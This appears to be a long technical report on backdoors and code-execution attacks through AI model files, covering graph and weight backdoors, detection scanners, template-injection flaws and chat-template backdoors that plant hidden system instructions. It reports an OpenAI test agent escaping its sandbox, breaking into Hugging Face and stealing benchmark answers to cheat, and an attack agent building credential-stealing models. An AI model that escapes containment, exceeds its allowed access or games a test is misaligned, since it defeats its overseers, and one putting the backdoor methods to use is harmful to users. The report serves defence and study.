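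The security company HiddenLayer calls this technique ShadowLogic. The added operations check the input for a trigger and change the result when they find it, so the attacker doesn't have to train anything. HiddenLayer's *Agentic ShadowLogic* lists earlier demonstrations on two kinds of image-recognition model and on Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft. It also describes tampering with web addresses in the tool calls of Phi-4, the successor to Phi-3. In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) used the method to switch off a language model's refusals.

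HiddenLayer reports that these backdoors survive fine-tuning, which is plausible because fine-tuning normally adjusts the weights and leaves the operations unchanged. HiddenLayer also says that they survive conversion to other formats, but this presumably requires a format that keeps the graph, since a file that holds only arrays has nowhere to store the extra operations. Graph backdoors should be easier to find than altered weights because an inspector can compare the operations with the published design.

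### Files hidden in the low-order bits

Weights can also carry data unrelated to the model. The last few binary digits of a weight, its low-order bits, barely affect its value, so they can hold other data. *EvilModel* (Wang, Liu and Cui, 2021) used them to store 36.9 megabytes of malware in a 178-megabyte image-recognition network, whose accuracy fell by less than 1%. None of the antivirus programs on the scanning service VirusTotal detected the malware.

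A file hidden in a model's weights does nothing by itself, because an inference engine uses weights only in arithmetic and never runs them as a program. A separate program has to collect the bits, rebuild the file and start it. An attacker who can already run such a program on the victim's machine could often download the malware directly. Hiding it in a model makes the download look innocent, which may help on a closely monitored network, but finding the program that extracts it is more urgent than finding the hidden file.

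Converting a model to the four-bit format that people commonly run on laptops would also destroy data hidden this way, because the rounding discards the low-order bits. In the Mir2k case, which a later section covers, the extra bytes were appended to GGUF files instead.

### Why weights are harder to inspect than text

A person can read a 250-line chat template in an afternoon and question any instruction that looks out of place. A weight file can't be reviewed this way because it contains billions of numbers, and no single number has a meaning that a reader could check.

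A small change to a model's weights can have a large effect on its behaviour. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazarus, veni foras*, altered seven of the more than 12,000 neurons (small computing units) in one layer of a model built to operate a command line. The model then issued a harmful command in at least 98.8% of tests that included a trigger and in none of those without it. The trigger was less reliable in a larger model, where it worked in 51% to 83.7% of tests. When two versions of a file are compared, a small malicious edit to weights is harder to spot than a sentence added to text, because legitimate fine-tuning and quantization also change weights throughout a model.

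A reviewer who can work out what a change does may still not know whether it is malicious. Bulut (2026), in *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, gives the example of a company that asks a supplier to make its coding model use a new internal web domain. This change looks much like a backdoor that sends data to an attacker's domain. Bulut therefore gives the reviewer a short description of what the fine-tuning was meant to do. A hub that receives a model from a stranger usually has only the stranger's description.

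### How well scanners detect altered weights

Microsoft's scanner, which Bullwinkel and colleagues developed, relies on models memorising some of their training data. It gives the suspect model only the template markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that taught them the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects pieces of text that recur in these outputs and tries each one as a possible trigger.

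The scanner then ranks the candidates by three signs of a real trigger: the model processes the trigger almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer moves away from the usual one. The scanner flags the model if any of the ten highest-ranked candidates changes the model's behaviour enough. It doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because partial or altered versions often work too.

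Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, with 270 million to 14 billion weights. The scanner caught 36 of the 41 that produced a fixed sentence and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of 13 clean models, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

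The scanner assumes that the attacker used a fixed trigger and that the model memorised the poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai found only weak signs of such memorisation in a backdoored model of their own (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026). The scanner's final step is also less general than its search for triggers. It used one measure for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so a backdoor with some other effect might need a new measure.

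Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The clean model never learns the hidden behaviour, so the two models still differ on prompts that resemble the trigger. In tests on eight backdoored models, ranking prompts by this difference placed those related to the trigger well above chance every time. The method requires a training run for each suspect model and a person to interpret the ranking. It helps much less when the trigger is an arbitrary string, because no ordinary prompt resembles one.

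Other detectors examine the weights more directly, including some for LoRA adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that people share instead of a whole fine-tuned model. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) reasoned that a backdoor is a simple rule, so it should concentrate an adapter's effect in few directions. One of their five measures is σ₁ / (σ₁ + … + σᵣ), where each σ is the strength of one independent direction in the adapter's change to the weights and σ₁ is the largest. They trained a classifier on these measures to separate clean adapters from backdoored ones.

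Bulut instead takes the difference between a base model and its fine-tuned version, produces a one-page summary of the words it affects most, and gives that summary to a large language model to read. Zeng and colleagues used AI agents to build a detector for their own attack. The table gives the results.

| Detector | What it needs besides the suspect | Altered models found | Clean models wrongly flagged |
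|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Nothing | 41 of 47 | 0 of 13 |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | Hundreds of adapters already labelled clean or backdoored | 150 of 150 adapters | 0 of 150 adapters |
| Bulut, summary of weight changes | Base model, clean fine-tuned versions, description of the intended change | 40 of 47 full models; 0 of 48 adapters | 7 of 320 full models; 0 of 48 adapters |
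| Bulut, comparison of outputs on six tasks | Base model, example tasks, description of the intended change | 46 of 47 full models; 41 of 48 adapters | 1 of 160 full models; 1 of 48 adapters |
| Zeng and colleagues | No clean reference model | 91.4% | 9.7% |

Differences between the two methods help explain why the classifier had a perfect score on adapters and Bulut's reader scored zero. The classifier was trained on 100 backdoored adapters for each base model, with the same two types of trigger as the test adapters. Bulut's reader was given no such examples, and half of its summary covered a part of the network that the adapters did not change. Bulut also worked mainly with one very small model and one kind of backdoor, in which generated code contacts the wrong web host. When the backdoor changed only one character of the host's name, the reader missed all 12 cases.

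False alarms are a serious problem at the scale of a hub. If the 9.7% rate held across the roughly 3.3 million public repositories on Hugging Face, a full scan would wrongly flag more than 300,000. Two leading language models had lower false alarm rates when they audited 103 unaltered public models. One flagged one model and the other flagged two, but Bulut notes that one of the auditors gave no verdict on 102 of the models.

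Few of these tests involved an attacker who was trying to avoid the detector. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with one backdoor, and training the model to escape detection cut the backdoor's success rate from 100% to between 13% and 48%. It is unclear whether such training would weaken other backdoors as much. Even a defender who knows the harmful behaviour in advance may not be able to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known harmful action to its trigger, and succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

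An agent's actions may be easier to check than its model's weights. A monitor built by Pallakonda and colleagues inspects each tool call before it runs and sends suspicious ones to a second model for review. In a test of 10,007 calls, it caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones, with an average delay of about half a second. However, all the malicious calls contained the same command, so the test did not measure how well the monitor detects others. The monitor also offers no protection when the harm is a false answer, as with PoisonGPT.

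## Configuration files and templates that run code on the host

An attacker who wants control of the host can run code through a model's configuration or chat template without changing the weights, so switching to safetensors doesn't prevent these attacks. Both files can be dangerous even though they are short enough to read in full and look safer than a pickle file of several gigabytes. A configuration can direct the loading library to Python files, which the library then runs. A chat template may be able to access the rest of the machine if its interpreter is unrestricted.

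### Python files that the configuration points to

The configuration of a package with remote code has an entry that links Transformers' general loading commands to classes in the package's Python files. When someone loads the model, the library reads the entry, downloads the files, imports them and builds the model from those classes.

Importing a Python file runs any statements outside its functions, before the library has read any weights. As with pickle, the attacker doesn't need to find a bug. They write an ordinary Python program and add a configuration entry that points to it.

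Transformers imports these files only if the user turns on an option called `trust_remote_code`. This is a sensible default, but once the option is on, it allows a file that collects passwords as well as one that defines a network layer. It also applies to whatever the repository contains at load time. Choosing an exact revision guards against later changes, but someone still has to read that revision first. If the Python files are in a different repository from the weights, the user has to choose the code's revision separately.

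The example code on the card of a model with a custom architecture usually includes the option, and a user who copies the code may not notice that they have given permission.

Two flaws that became public in mid-2026 allowed a stranger's Python code to run even when the user had not turned on the option that permits it.

### Two flaws in Transformers that bypassed a refusal

On June 4, 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw in Transformers, CVE-2026-4372, that let a model's configuration run an attacker's code during an ordinary load. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that the attack worked even when the user had refused remote code, so organisations that followed Hugging Face's security guidance were also exposed.

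According to *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, the Transformers library copied settings from the configuration file without filtering them. An attacker could therefore put the name of a repository they controlled into a field that the library used internally. The library would then download Python code from that repository and run it with all the user's privileges.

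This design made the attack hard to notice because the harmful code was in a different repository. Someone searching the suspect package for Python files could have found none, and the package could also have had safetensors weights and a normal chat template. Only one line in the configuration would have been wrong, and a reader would have needed to know that the field shouldn't be there. eSecurity Planet's *Hugging Face Vulnerability Allows Remote Code Execution* lists cloud credentials, keys for remote login and access tokens among what an attacker could have taken.

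Version 5.3.0 of Transformers fixed the flaw, but published accounts differ on which earlier versions had it. The official record, published on May 24, covers every version before 5.3.0. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) gives a narrower range, from 4.56.0 through 5.2.x. The narrower range may be more exact, since vulnerability records often name only the version with the fix. Because this is uncertain, updating is the safe course for anyone still running an older 4.x version.

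The accounts also differ on how serious the flaw was. The official description calls it critical, whereas OSV's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026) rates it 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high. The scoring system gives a lower score when an attack needs the victim to do something. Here the victim has to load the model, which is a weak safeguard in a library whose main purpose is loading models.

The other flaw became public a day before Pluto's disclosure. OSV's *CVE-2026-5241* (2026) describes a problem in how version 5.2.0 loaded LightGlue, a model that matches points between two images. A LightGlue configuration contains a second configuration for another model, and a value in the package could override the user's refusal to run remote code. This flaw affected far fewer people because it concerned one kind of model, but its cause was similar, since in both cases the library let an untrusted file control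 a decision that belonged to the user.

### The template flaw in llama-cpp-python

The best-known vulnerability that let a chat template run code on the host is CVE-2024-34359, which became public in May 2024. The flaw was in llama-cpp-python, a package that lets Python programs use llama.cpp, and not in llama.cpp itself.

According to OSV's *CVE-2024-34359* (2024), the vulnerability arose because llama-cpp-python passed the chat template in a GGUF file's metadata to the ordinary Jinja2 interpreter, which places few limits on a template. The package did this when a program opened the file, then ran the template whenever it turned a conversation into a prompt.

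Jinja2 templates can read the attributes of Python objects and call their methods. A chat template needs some of this ability, for example to read the role of each message or remove stray spaces. But Python objects are linked to their classes, and through these to much of the running program, so a hostile template can follow the links to a function that runs operating-system commands. Security researchers call this server-side template injection and knew it from websites long before chat templates existed.

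Jinja2's ordinary interpreter is meant for trusted templates, such as those on a website, where the site's own developers write the templates and only the data comes from strangers. llama-cpp-python used it on templates from model packages that anyone could have published.

A GGUF file could therefore take over a user's machine when they chatted with the model. These users may well have chosen GGUF to avoid the dangers of pickle. Unlike malicious pickle code, this code ran only when the package first built a prompt, so a model could load without trouble and the code could still compromise the machine when the user sent the first message.

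Kodem's *CVE-2024-34359* rates the flaw critical and lists versions 0.2.30 to 0.2.71 as affected. Version 0.2.72 fixed it by running templates in Jinja2's sandboxed interpreter. But developers of any other Python program that runs chat templates have to choose the sandboxed interpreter themselves, and some had not done so by November 2026, according to an account of JFrog's findings discussed below.

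### What sandboxed rendering does and does not prevent

Jinja2's sandbox is part of the interpreter and blocks any lookup or call in a template that leads into Python's internals. Transformers and the patched llama-cpp-python use a stricter version that also prevents templates from changing the lists and dictionaries they receive. Ordinary chat templates still work because they only read messages and produce text.

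This blocks the kind of attack that CVE-2024-34359 allowed, but it has several limits:

- The sandbox can have flaws of its own. Jinja2's developers fixed one in version 3.1.6, in March 2025, that let a template escape and run Python code. Jinja2 is a separate package, so updating Transformers does not necessarily update the sandbox.
- A template can call any function that the host program gives it. If a developer adds a helper function that reads files, the sandbox has no way of knowing that a stranger's template should not use it.
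- A template can still waste the computer's time or memory, for instance with loops that produce an enormous text. This could make a shared server unavailable to its other users.
- The sandbox does not judge the text that a template produces, so a template can still add hidden instructions to a prompt.

A sandbox inside the template interpreter also restricts only the template, so it does not affect remote code or pickle files. A container or virtual machine around the whole inference engine restricts all three, though less precisely. For example, a container would not stop a hostile template from reading a password stored in the same container. Using both is sensible, because the container limits the damage if a template escapes the interpreter.

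llama.cpp avoids this particular route by using its own interpreter, which has no Python objects for a template to follow. The remaining danger is an ordinary programming error in that interpreter, which a hostile template might exploit to corrupt memory.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, an attacker used a template in a dataset's configuration to run code on Hugging Face's own servers. Those servers process the datasets that people upload, so the attacker didn't have to persuade anyone to download or open anything.

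Hugging Face first described the incident on July 16 in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), while it was still investigating. It published a longer account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on July 27. The security writer Bruce Schneier reproduces the longer account's summary in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The table shows where Hugging Face's two accounts differ.

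| Subject | July 16 disclosure | July 27 timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Way in | Two paths that ran code: a loader for remote code and a template in the dataset's configuration | One path that revealed local files and one template that ran code, both through the same loader |
| Attacker | An autonomous AI agent using an unknown model | An agent that OpenAI was testing |
| Period | Movement between internal systems "over a weekend" | July 9 to July 13 |
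| Data accessed | A limited set of internal datasets; effect on customers still under review | Five datasets connected with the test, plus operational records of search queries |
| Software supply chain | Container images and published packages clean | The agent got into the source-control systems, but no customer-facing packages were affected |

The most important correction is that only one of the two attack paths, the template, ran code; the first disclosure said both did. The other path used a feature of HDF5, a scientific data format, that lets a file keep its contents in a separate file. The attacker used this feature to make the loader read files on the server as though they were part of the dataset. This revealed secret keys and the source code of the program processing the dataset, which may have helped the attacker find the template flaw. A data-only format is therefore unsafe if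 it can make the loader open other files, even if it never runs code.

Before these attempts, the attacker had tried to make the server request credentials from its cloud provider's internal address, according to the security software company Elastic. Hugging Face's list of permitted web addresses stopped this. The attacker then turned to files and code on the server itself, which the list did not cover.

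After the template ran code on one server, the attack resembled a conventional intrusion. The agent collected cloud credentials and moved into other internal systems. HiddenLayer reports that the agent gained administrator control over several clusters, the groups of machines that run Hugging Face's services. It sent the results of its commands back through Hugging Face's interface and datasets it controlled. Investigators recovered about 17,600 of its actions.

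### How investigators traced the attack to OpenAI

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its models could find and exploit software flaws, and had reduced the models' usual refusals for the test. According to the timeline's summary, the agent escaped its restricted environment through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. It then took over a code-testing service on the public internet and used it as a base.

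Hugging Face believes the agent guessed that the hub might hold the benchmark's solutions and broke in to steal them instead of solving the tasks. OpenAI agrees that the agent was trying to cheat. The data the agent took fits this explanation, since the names and contents of all five datasets suggested a link to ExploitGym or a related benchmark, CyberGym.

According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI did not realise at first that its own agents were responsible. On July 19, it discovered the attack on its package server and began revoking credentials. The next day, it asked Hugging Face to revoke some Hugging Face credentials it had found in its investigation. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them, and OpenAI then understood that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

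OpenAI disclosed this on July 21, when its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*). OpenAI initially named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. Its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* later specified that the main model was an internal research prototype it had never intended to release.

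The attribution is well supported, because OpenAI had strong reason to avoid it and its own investigation found Hugging Face credentials. But the two companies' accounts are not fully independent. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline. OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike check its main findings, and asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own report.

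### Damage and repairs

Hugging Face found no evidence that the agent had tampered with public models. Such tampering would be serious, because an altered copy of a popular model on the hub would reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards. The agent was apparently after test answers, so the lack of tampering is weak evidence of what an attacker with a different goal could have done with the same access.

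Hugging Face closed both paths through the dataset loader, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules for what can run on its clusters and changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a person within minutes at any hour. As a precaution, it advised all users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for unusual activity.

The flaw that let code run was similar to the one in llama-cpp-python two years earlier, since both programs ran a template written by a stranger. In llama-cpp-python, a hostile GGUF file could take over one user's machine. The consequences were larger here because the template ran on a server that processes everyone's uploads, and such a server may have credentials for many other systems. Companies that automatically test, convert or preview models from strangers have the same exposure.

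### An AI agent that published fake models

On November 24, 2026, JFrog published *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, a report on fake models that an AI agent had uploaded to Hugging Face that day. The main published account of its findings is ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026). The agent was ARTEX, a system for carrying out cyberattacks, which was using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a reseller. Unlike the agent in the July incident, it was apparently following instructions from a person, whom JFrog has not identified.

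The first fake model was described as an adapted version of a small Llama model. Its configuration pointed to credential-stealing Python files that would run if the user allowed remote code. The agent had also put the same code in two pickle files and written a chat template designed to escape Jinja2's sandbox. The attack would succeed if any one of these three methods worked.

The code searched the settings of running programs for passwords and keys. It also looked for the token that a program uses to identify itself to Kubernetes, a system that manages containers across many machines. It then uploaded what it found to the attacker's Hugging Face repository. On a company's network monitors, the upload would have looked like traffic to a site that the company's developers use every day.

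Fourteen seconds after the agent uploaded the model, the malicious code ran on the agent's own machine. The agent was testing its work, and the code stole its data as it would have stolen a victim's. The stolen data included the agent's OpenAI key, its database password and a list of its tasks. It also showed that the same agent was running a phishing server and a network of relays to disguise the source of internet traffic. JFrog was highly confident that an ARTEX agent had built the models, largely because of this leak. A more careful attacker would not have left such direct evidence.

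The agent next uploaded nine malformed repositories, apparently to test how a tokenizer loader would handle them. About five hours after the first model appeared, the same account, now under another name, published a second fake model that had no weights. Hugging Face displayed no warning on it. A pickle scanner had nothing to examine because all the malicious code was in ordinary Python files.

The attack worked without model weights because remote code runs before the library looks for them, so any error about missing weights would come after the theft. The code searched for folders and database settings that suggested a particular model-serving system. Such services may load models unattended, and an automatic retry after the error could run the code again.

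Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories the same day: the two fake models, the nine tests, and two repositories for storing stolen data. The storage repositories were empty, and JFrog found no outside victim. This is fairly good evidence that the attack failed, because the code was built to send its results to Hugging Face, where investigators could look for them. The models were also online for less than a day.

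Up-to-date versions of Transformers and PyTorch with default settings would have blocked all three methods in the first model. Users were at risk if they had turned on remote code, used older software or ran a server that processes templates with plain Jinja2.

ThreatRoundup also recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it. Few such servers need to publish models, so the rule should cause little trouble. The rule would have stopped this theft even after the code had run, but an attacker could get around it by sending the data to another site the server was allowed to reach.

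## Chat templates that change what the model is told

Even a fully sandboxed chat template produces the model's entire input, so an attacker who adds one instruction to the template can change the model's answers without altering any weights.

Developers fixed CVE-2024-34359 with a sandbox, but a sandbox can't block hidden instructions, because legitimate templates also need to add text to the prompt. The attack in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Hidden Instructions in LLM Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) used only conditions, loops and string joining, and an engine that blocked them could no longer run ordinary templates.

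### How the added text gains authority

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BadTemplate*, write a single turn of a conversation as a formula:

x = b ⊕ r ⊕ m ⊕ e

Here b is the marker that begins the turn, r is the role (system, user or assistant), m is the message, e is the marker that ends the turn, and ⊕ means joining one piece of text to the next. An altered template can produce this instead:

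x = b ⊕ r ⊕ s ⊕ m ⊕ e

The attacker chooses the text that the template adds to a message. No marker separates this text from the original message, so the model processes both as coming from the role assigned to that message.

The choice of role matters because developers train chat models to give system messages priority over user messages. A system message normally comes from the company that runs the service, but the model cannot check who wrote it. When Wang and colleagues tested their added instruction on a Llama model with 70 billion weights, it worked better in the system message than in the user message on all five tasks.

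The user doesn't see any of this, because a chat application shows the messages as the user and the model wrote them, and only the engine handles the finished prompt. A filter that checks the user's messages usually runs before the template does, so it checks only a harmless question and lets it through.

*LLM Backdoors at the Inference Level* (Fogel, 2025) goes further and claims that attackers can "bypass all existing security controls" this way. That is too strong, because a filter on the model's output runs after the template and might well block an unfamiliar web address, though a wrong date would not trigger it.

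### From one model to eighteen

Fogel published the idea in July 2025 for Pillar Security, a company that sells protection for AI systems. The demonstration used Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model. With the altered template, the model told jokes and answered general questions as usual, but it included a malicious script when asked for web-page code. Phi-4-mini needs a custom template to call tools, so a user would expect unfamiliar code there. Fogel thought simpler models were at lower risk because users often run them with a template built into the engine.

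A demonstration on one model does not show whether the attack works on others. In *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation*, Fogel (2026) describes how he presented the finding at a security conference and met Omer Hofman of Fujitsu Research of Europe, whose team had the equipment to test it on a large scale. Their joint paper appeared in February 2026. *BadTemplate*, from the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China, came out the same month and does not cite Pillar's work, so the two groups seem to have had the idea independently.

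Pillar has a commercial interest in the result because its product flags suspicious templates. However, the joint team released its code and raw results, so others can check the numbers.

### Wrong answers and planted links

Fogel and colleagues altered the templates of 18 models from seven families: Llama, Qwen, Mistral, Gemma, Phi, GPT-OSS and Aya Expanse. The models ranged from one billion to 72 billion weights. The block added to the templates checked for a trigger phrase of four to six words that could easily occur in a normal question, and inserted an instruction only when the phrase appeared.

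The first experiment used an instruction to give wrong but plausible answers. Each model answered 500 factual questions in each of four conditions, using a clean or altered template with or without the trigger. Comparing the conditions tests whether the trigger phrase alone confused a model and whether the altered template damaged its ordinary answers. The table gives three models' accuracy on llama.cpp.

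| Template | Trigger | Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) | Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | Mistral (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Absent | 96.0% | 92.2% | 85.8% |
| Clean | Present | 95.0% | 94.6% | 88.6% |
| Altered | Absent | 95.8% | 92.2% | 86.0% |
| Altered | Present | 7.2% | 9.8% | 2.6% |

Across all 18 models, average accuracy fell from 89.6% with the clean template to 14.8% with the altered template when its trigger was present. The largest Llama model got one question in 500 right. The main exception was the smaller of two Qwen 3 models, which still answered 67.6% correctly.

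The wrong answers were hard to spot. One model named Sydney as the capital of Australia and Aldous Huxley as the author of *1984*, with the same sentence structure and confidence as its correct answers. Someone who needed to ask these questions would be unlikely to notice the errors.

In the second experiment, the inserted instruction made the model add a link that the attacker chose. The link could be visible in the answer, hidden in parts of the output that readers don't normally see, or encoded so that a simple text search would miss it. The average success rates were about 0.90 for visible links, 0.81 for hidden ones and 0.67 for encoded ones. No model produced the link in any of the other three conditions. These rates measure how often the model added the link, not how many people were harmed, because a link harms only people who follow it or software that fetches it automatically.

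The researchers repeated both experiments with three models on four inference engines: llama.cpp, Ollama, vLLM and SGLang. Accuracy under attack stayed below 10% in all 12 combinations. The success rate of the planted links ranged from about 55% to 100% and varied more between models than between engines. One would expect this if the effect comes from how the model responds to its prompt, since every engine that runs the altered template gives the model the same instruction.

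Testing is a poor way to find such a backdoor. Without the trigger phrase, the altered template produces the same text as the clean one, byte for byte, so the model receives the same input. Running every public benchmark would not reveal the backdoor unless one of the questions happened to contain the phrase. A backdoor in the weights, by contrast, changes numbers that every answer depends on, so it could affect answers even without the trigger.

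Reading the file is much more promising. The added block was visible and fewer than ten lines long, although some templates have hundreds of lines. Anyone who compared the file with the original would find the change.

### Agents that follow hidden instructions

In a later version of the study, titled *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel and colleagues extended the attack to agents, using two public benchmarks. AgentDojo gives an agent simulated jobs in banking, office work, messaging and travel. Agent Security Bench covers a wider range of attacks and includes some standard defences. They counted an attack as successful if the agent took the action the attacker wanted.

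Those defences target prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. One puts markers around text to show where it begins and ends, another adds a warning not to follow other instructions, and the third repeats the user's task after each tool result. The table gives the attack's success rate for each model.

| Test | Mistral (8 billion weights) | GPT-OSS (20 billion) | Qwen 3 (8 billion) |
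|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, attack | 60.9% | 68.9% | 19.2% |
| Agent Security Bench, clean template and no trigger | 1.7% | 17.2% | 6.2% |
| Agent Security Bench, attack | 83.0% | 33.5% | 15.8% |
| Attack with markers around text | 78.7% | 29.5% | 11.5% |
| Attack with a warning | 36.2% | 23.5% | 17.5% |
| Attack with the task repeated | 82.0% | 32.5% | 16.3% |

The 83% is the highest rate in the table and is not typical. On Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS took the attacker's action in 17.2% of cases with a clean template, and the attack raised that rate by only about 16 percentage points. It raised Qwen 3's rate by less than ten points.

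Most of the defences made little difference because they help a model trust web pages and tool results less than the user's request, but the template puts its instruction among those the agent is supposed to obey. Marking off other text therefore doesn't affect the instruction, and repeating the user's task doesn't remove it.

The warning was an exception for Mistral, where it cut the success rate by more than half, probably because a warning is itself an instruction and competed directly with the attacker's. More than one attempt in three still succeeded, and the warning had no such effect on Qwen 3.

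Fogel and colleagues conclude that Qwen 3's low rates reflect how the model works through a task and are not a safety feature. They read its written reasoning in the AgentDojo runs where the attack failed and found few refusals. In about 46% of these runs, the model focused on the user's task and passed over the added instruction. In another 28% it ran out of tokens while still reasoning, and in 15% it tried to carry out the instruction but got an account number wrong. The researchers also gave the other two models a different form of the instruction, so the three models' rates are not strictly comparable.

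In every successful AgentDojo attack on Qwen 3, the model's reasoning mentioned the injected instruction. A monitor that read the reasoning could have caught those cases before the agent acted.

The attack also made the agents complete fewer of their users' tasks. In AgentDojo, GPT-OSS's completion rate fell from 54% to 34%, and Mistral's fell from 35% to 16%. A user might notice that many failures, but would more likely blame the model than the template.

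### Two demonstrations with few trials

Fogel and colleagues also ran two demonstrations in more realistic settings. In the first, an agent based on a Qwen 3 model with 14 billion weights bought items from an imitation web shop. The trigger was part of the normal checkout process, so the user did not have to type a specific phrase. The agent sent six fields of the buyer's payment details, including the card's security code, to a server the researchers controlled. The card was fictitious and the shop ran on the researchers' own machine.

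In the second demonstration, the altered template made OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, add a malicious script to a web application it was writing. When the application ran, the script sent out a login token for the code editor and data about the user's session. The script was part of the finished application, so it could have kept working after someone replaced the model.

These demonstrations show that the harm is possible, but not how often it would occur. The shop agent had four trials with the trigger and three without it, and the coding agent had five of each. Four successes in four trials would not rule out a true success rate of 50%. The benchmark results, with hundreds of runs per model, are much better evidence of frequency.

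### BadTemplate's classifiers

Wang and colleagues studied a narrower kind of harm. Their models classified short texts, for example as spam or legitimate, and the attacker wanted every text containing the trigger to receive one chosen label.

Unlike the template in the joint study, theirs adds the same instruction to every conversation and relies on the model to detect the trigger. Anyone who examined a finished prompt would therefore find the instruction, whereas the joint study's template adds it only after the trigger appears. A permanent instruction can also make the model worse at ordinary tasks. On texts without the trigger, the altered template reduced one Mistral model's accuracy on spam from 77% to 52%, though most of the other changes were small.

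The researchers tested six open models by altering their templates. They also tested three models that they treated as closed: Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3.2. They could not alter these models' templates, so they put the same instruction in the system prompt. The table gives the results when the trigger was a single word.

| Task | Categories | Chosen label's share with no attack | Success on six open models | Success on the other three |
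|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative reviews | 2 | 50% | 47% to 100% | 100% |
| Spam messages | 2 | 50% | 65% to 100% | 100% |
| News topics | 4 | 25% | 49% to 100% | 100% |
| Product reviews by type of product | 6 | 17% | 17% to 79% | 93% to 100% |
| Subjects of encyclopedia-style entries | 14 | 7% | 34% to 94% | 100% |

The other columns have to be compared with the third because the test sets included texts that already belonged in the attacker's chosen category, and these counted as successes. In a task with two categories, a rate of 50% therefore means the attack had no effect. By this standard, it had no effect on one model in the review task and on another in the product task, but it was highly effective in most combinations of model and task.

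The prompts also contained four worked examples from each category, and the attack was weaker when the researchers left them out. Chatbot users rarely supply such examples. The joint study is closer to ordinary use because its models answered plain questions.

The near-perfect results on the last three models show that capable models follow such an instruction very reliably once it is in the system prompt. They are not evidence of a danger from hubs, because nobody downloads a template for Gemini or GPT-4o mini. The companies that run those models write the prompts themselves.

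### Whether better instruction-following increases the danger

Both groups argue more broadly that if the attack works because models obey instructions, models that obey better should be easier to exploit. Fogel concludes that what matters most about a model is "who controls the template that constructs its input", not whether the model is aligned, meaning trained to behave as its developers intend.

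The direct evidence for this is thin. Fogel and colleagues compared the success of planted links with scores on SORRY-Bench, a test of how models handle unsafe requests. Models with high scores inserted the link in 92% to 100% of cases. But the comparison covers only five models, all rated "high" or "very high", so it cannot show that lower scores go with lower risk. SORRY-Bench also measures refusals, which are only one part of following instructions. The researchers acknowledge that they found only a correlation.

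Their full results are a better test of the claim. In the Llama family, success with visible links rose with model size, from 39% in the smallest model to 64%, 85% and 100% in the largest, while accuracy under attack fell. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 and Gemma families also gave more wrong answers under attack. This fits the claim, because larger models generally follow instructions better.

Other results show that a general tendency to obey cannot explain why a model follows one hidden instruction and neglects another. Both Qwen 3 models inserted the visible link every time, yet resisted the instruction to answer wrongly better than any Qwen 2.5 model. With encoded links, the smallest Llama model succeeded in 80% of cases and the eight-billion-parameter Llama model in none.

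Larger models also have other abilities that these attacks require. A model must know the right answer to deliberately give a convincing wrong one, and it must be able to encode a link to hide one that way. The trend may therefore reflect general capability as much as instruction-following. An experiment could separate the two by training one model to follow instructions to different degrees and attacking each version, but neither group did this.

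A model can't tell an honest system message from a forged one, so it can't protect itself by obeying only the right author. It could still refuse requests that are wrong whoever makes them, such as sending a stranger someone's card details, and training could make it more likely to refuse. Training seems much less likely to help when the hidden instruction looks harmless, such as a request to recommend one product or assign one label.

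### What scanners missed and how platforms replied

Fogel and colleagues uploaded two altered GGUF files to Hugging Face, one for each of the first two experiments. Hugging Face's checks for malware, unsafe deserialization and leaked secrets, which included commercial scanners, raised no warnings. Anyone could have downloaded the files until the researchers removed them. Wang and colleagues report that Hugging Face's checks also missed their altered templates.

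This is not surprising, because the scanners look for code that attacks the host and these templates contain none. So a clean result on the model's page is no evidence about what the template adds to a prompt. Düzgün has since found altered templates in real malicious models, the Mir2k and timdedid uploads, which a later section covers.

GPT-4o missed most of the altered templates in a test by Wang and colleagues, even though a language model can read a template and judge what the text means. They asked it about each of 40 altered templates five times. It flagged them in 15 of the 200 attempts, or 7.5%, and never flagged 35 of the templates. It raised no false alarms about clean templates.

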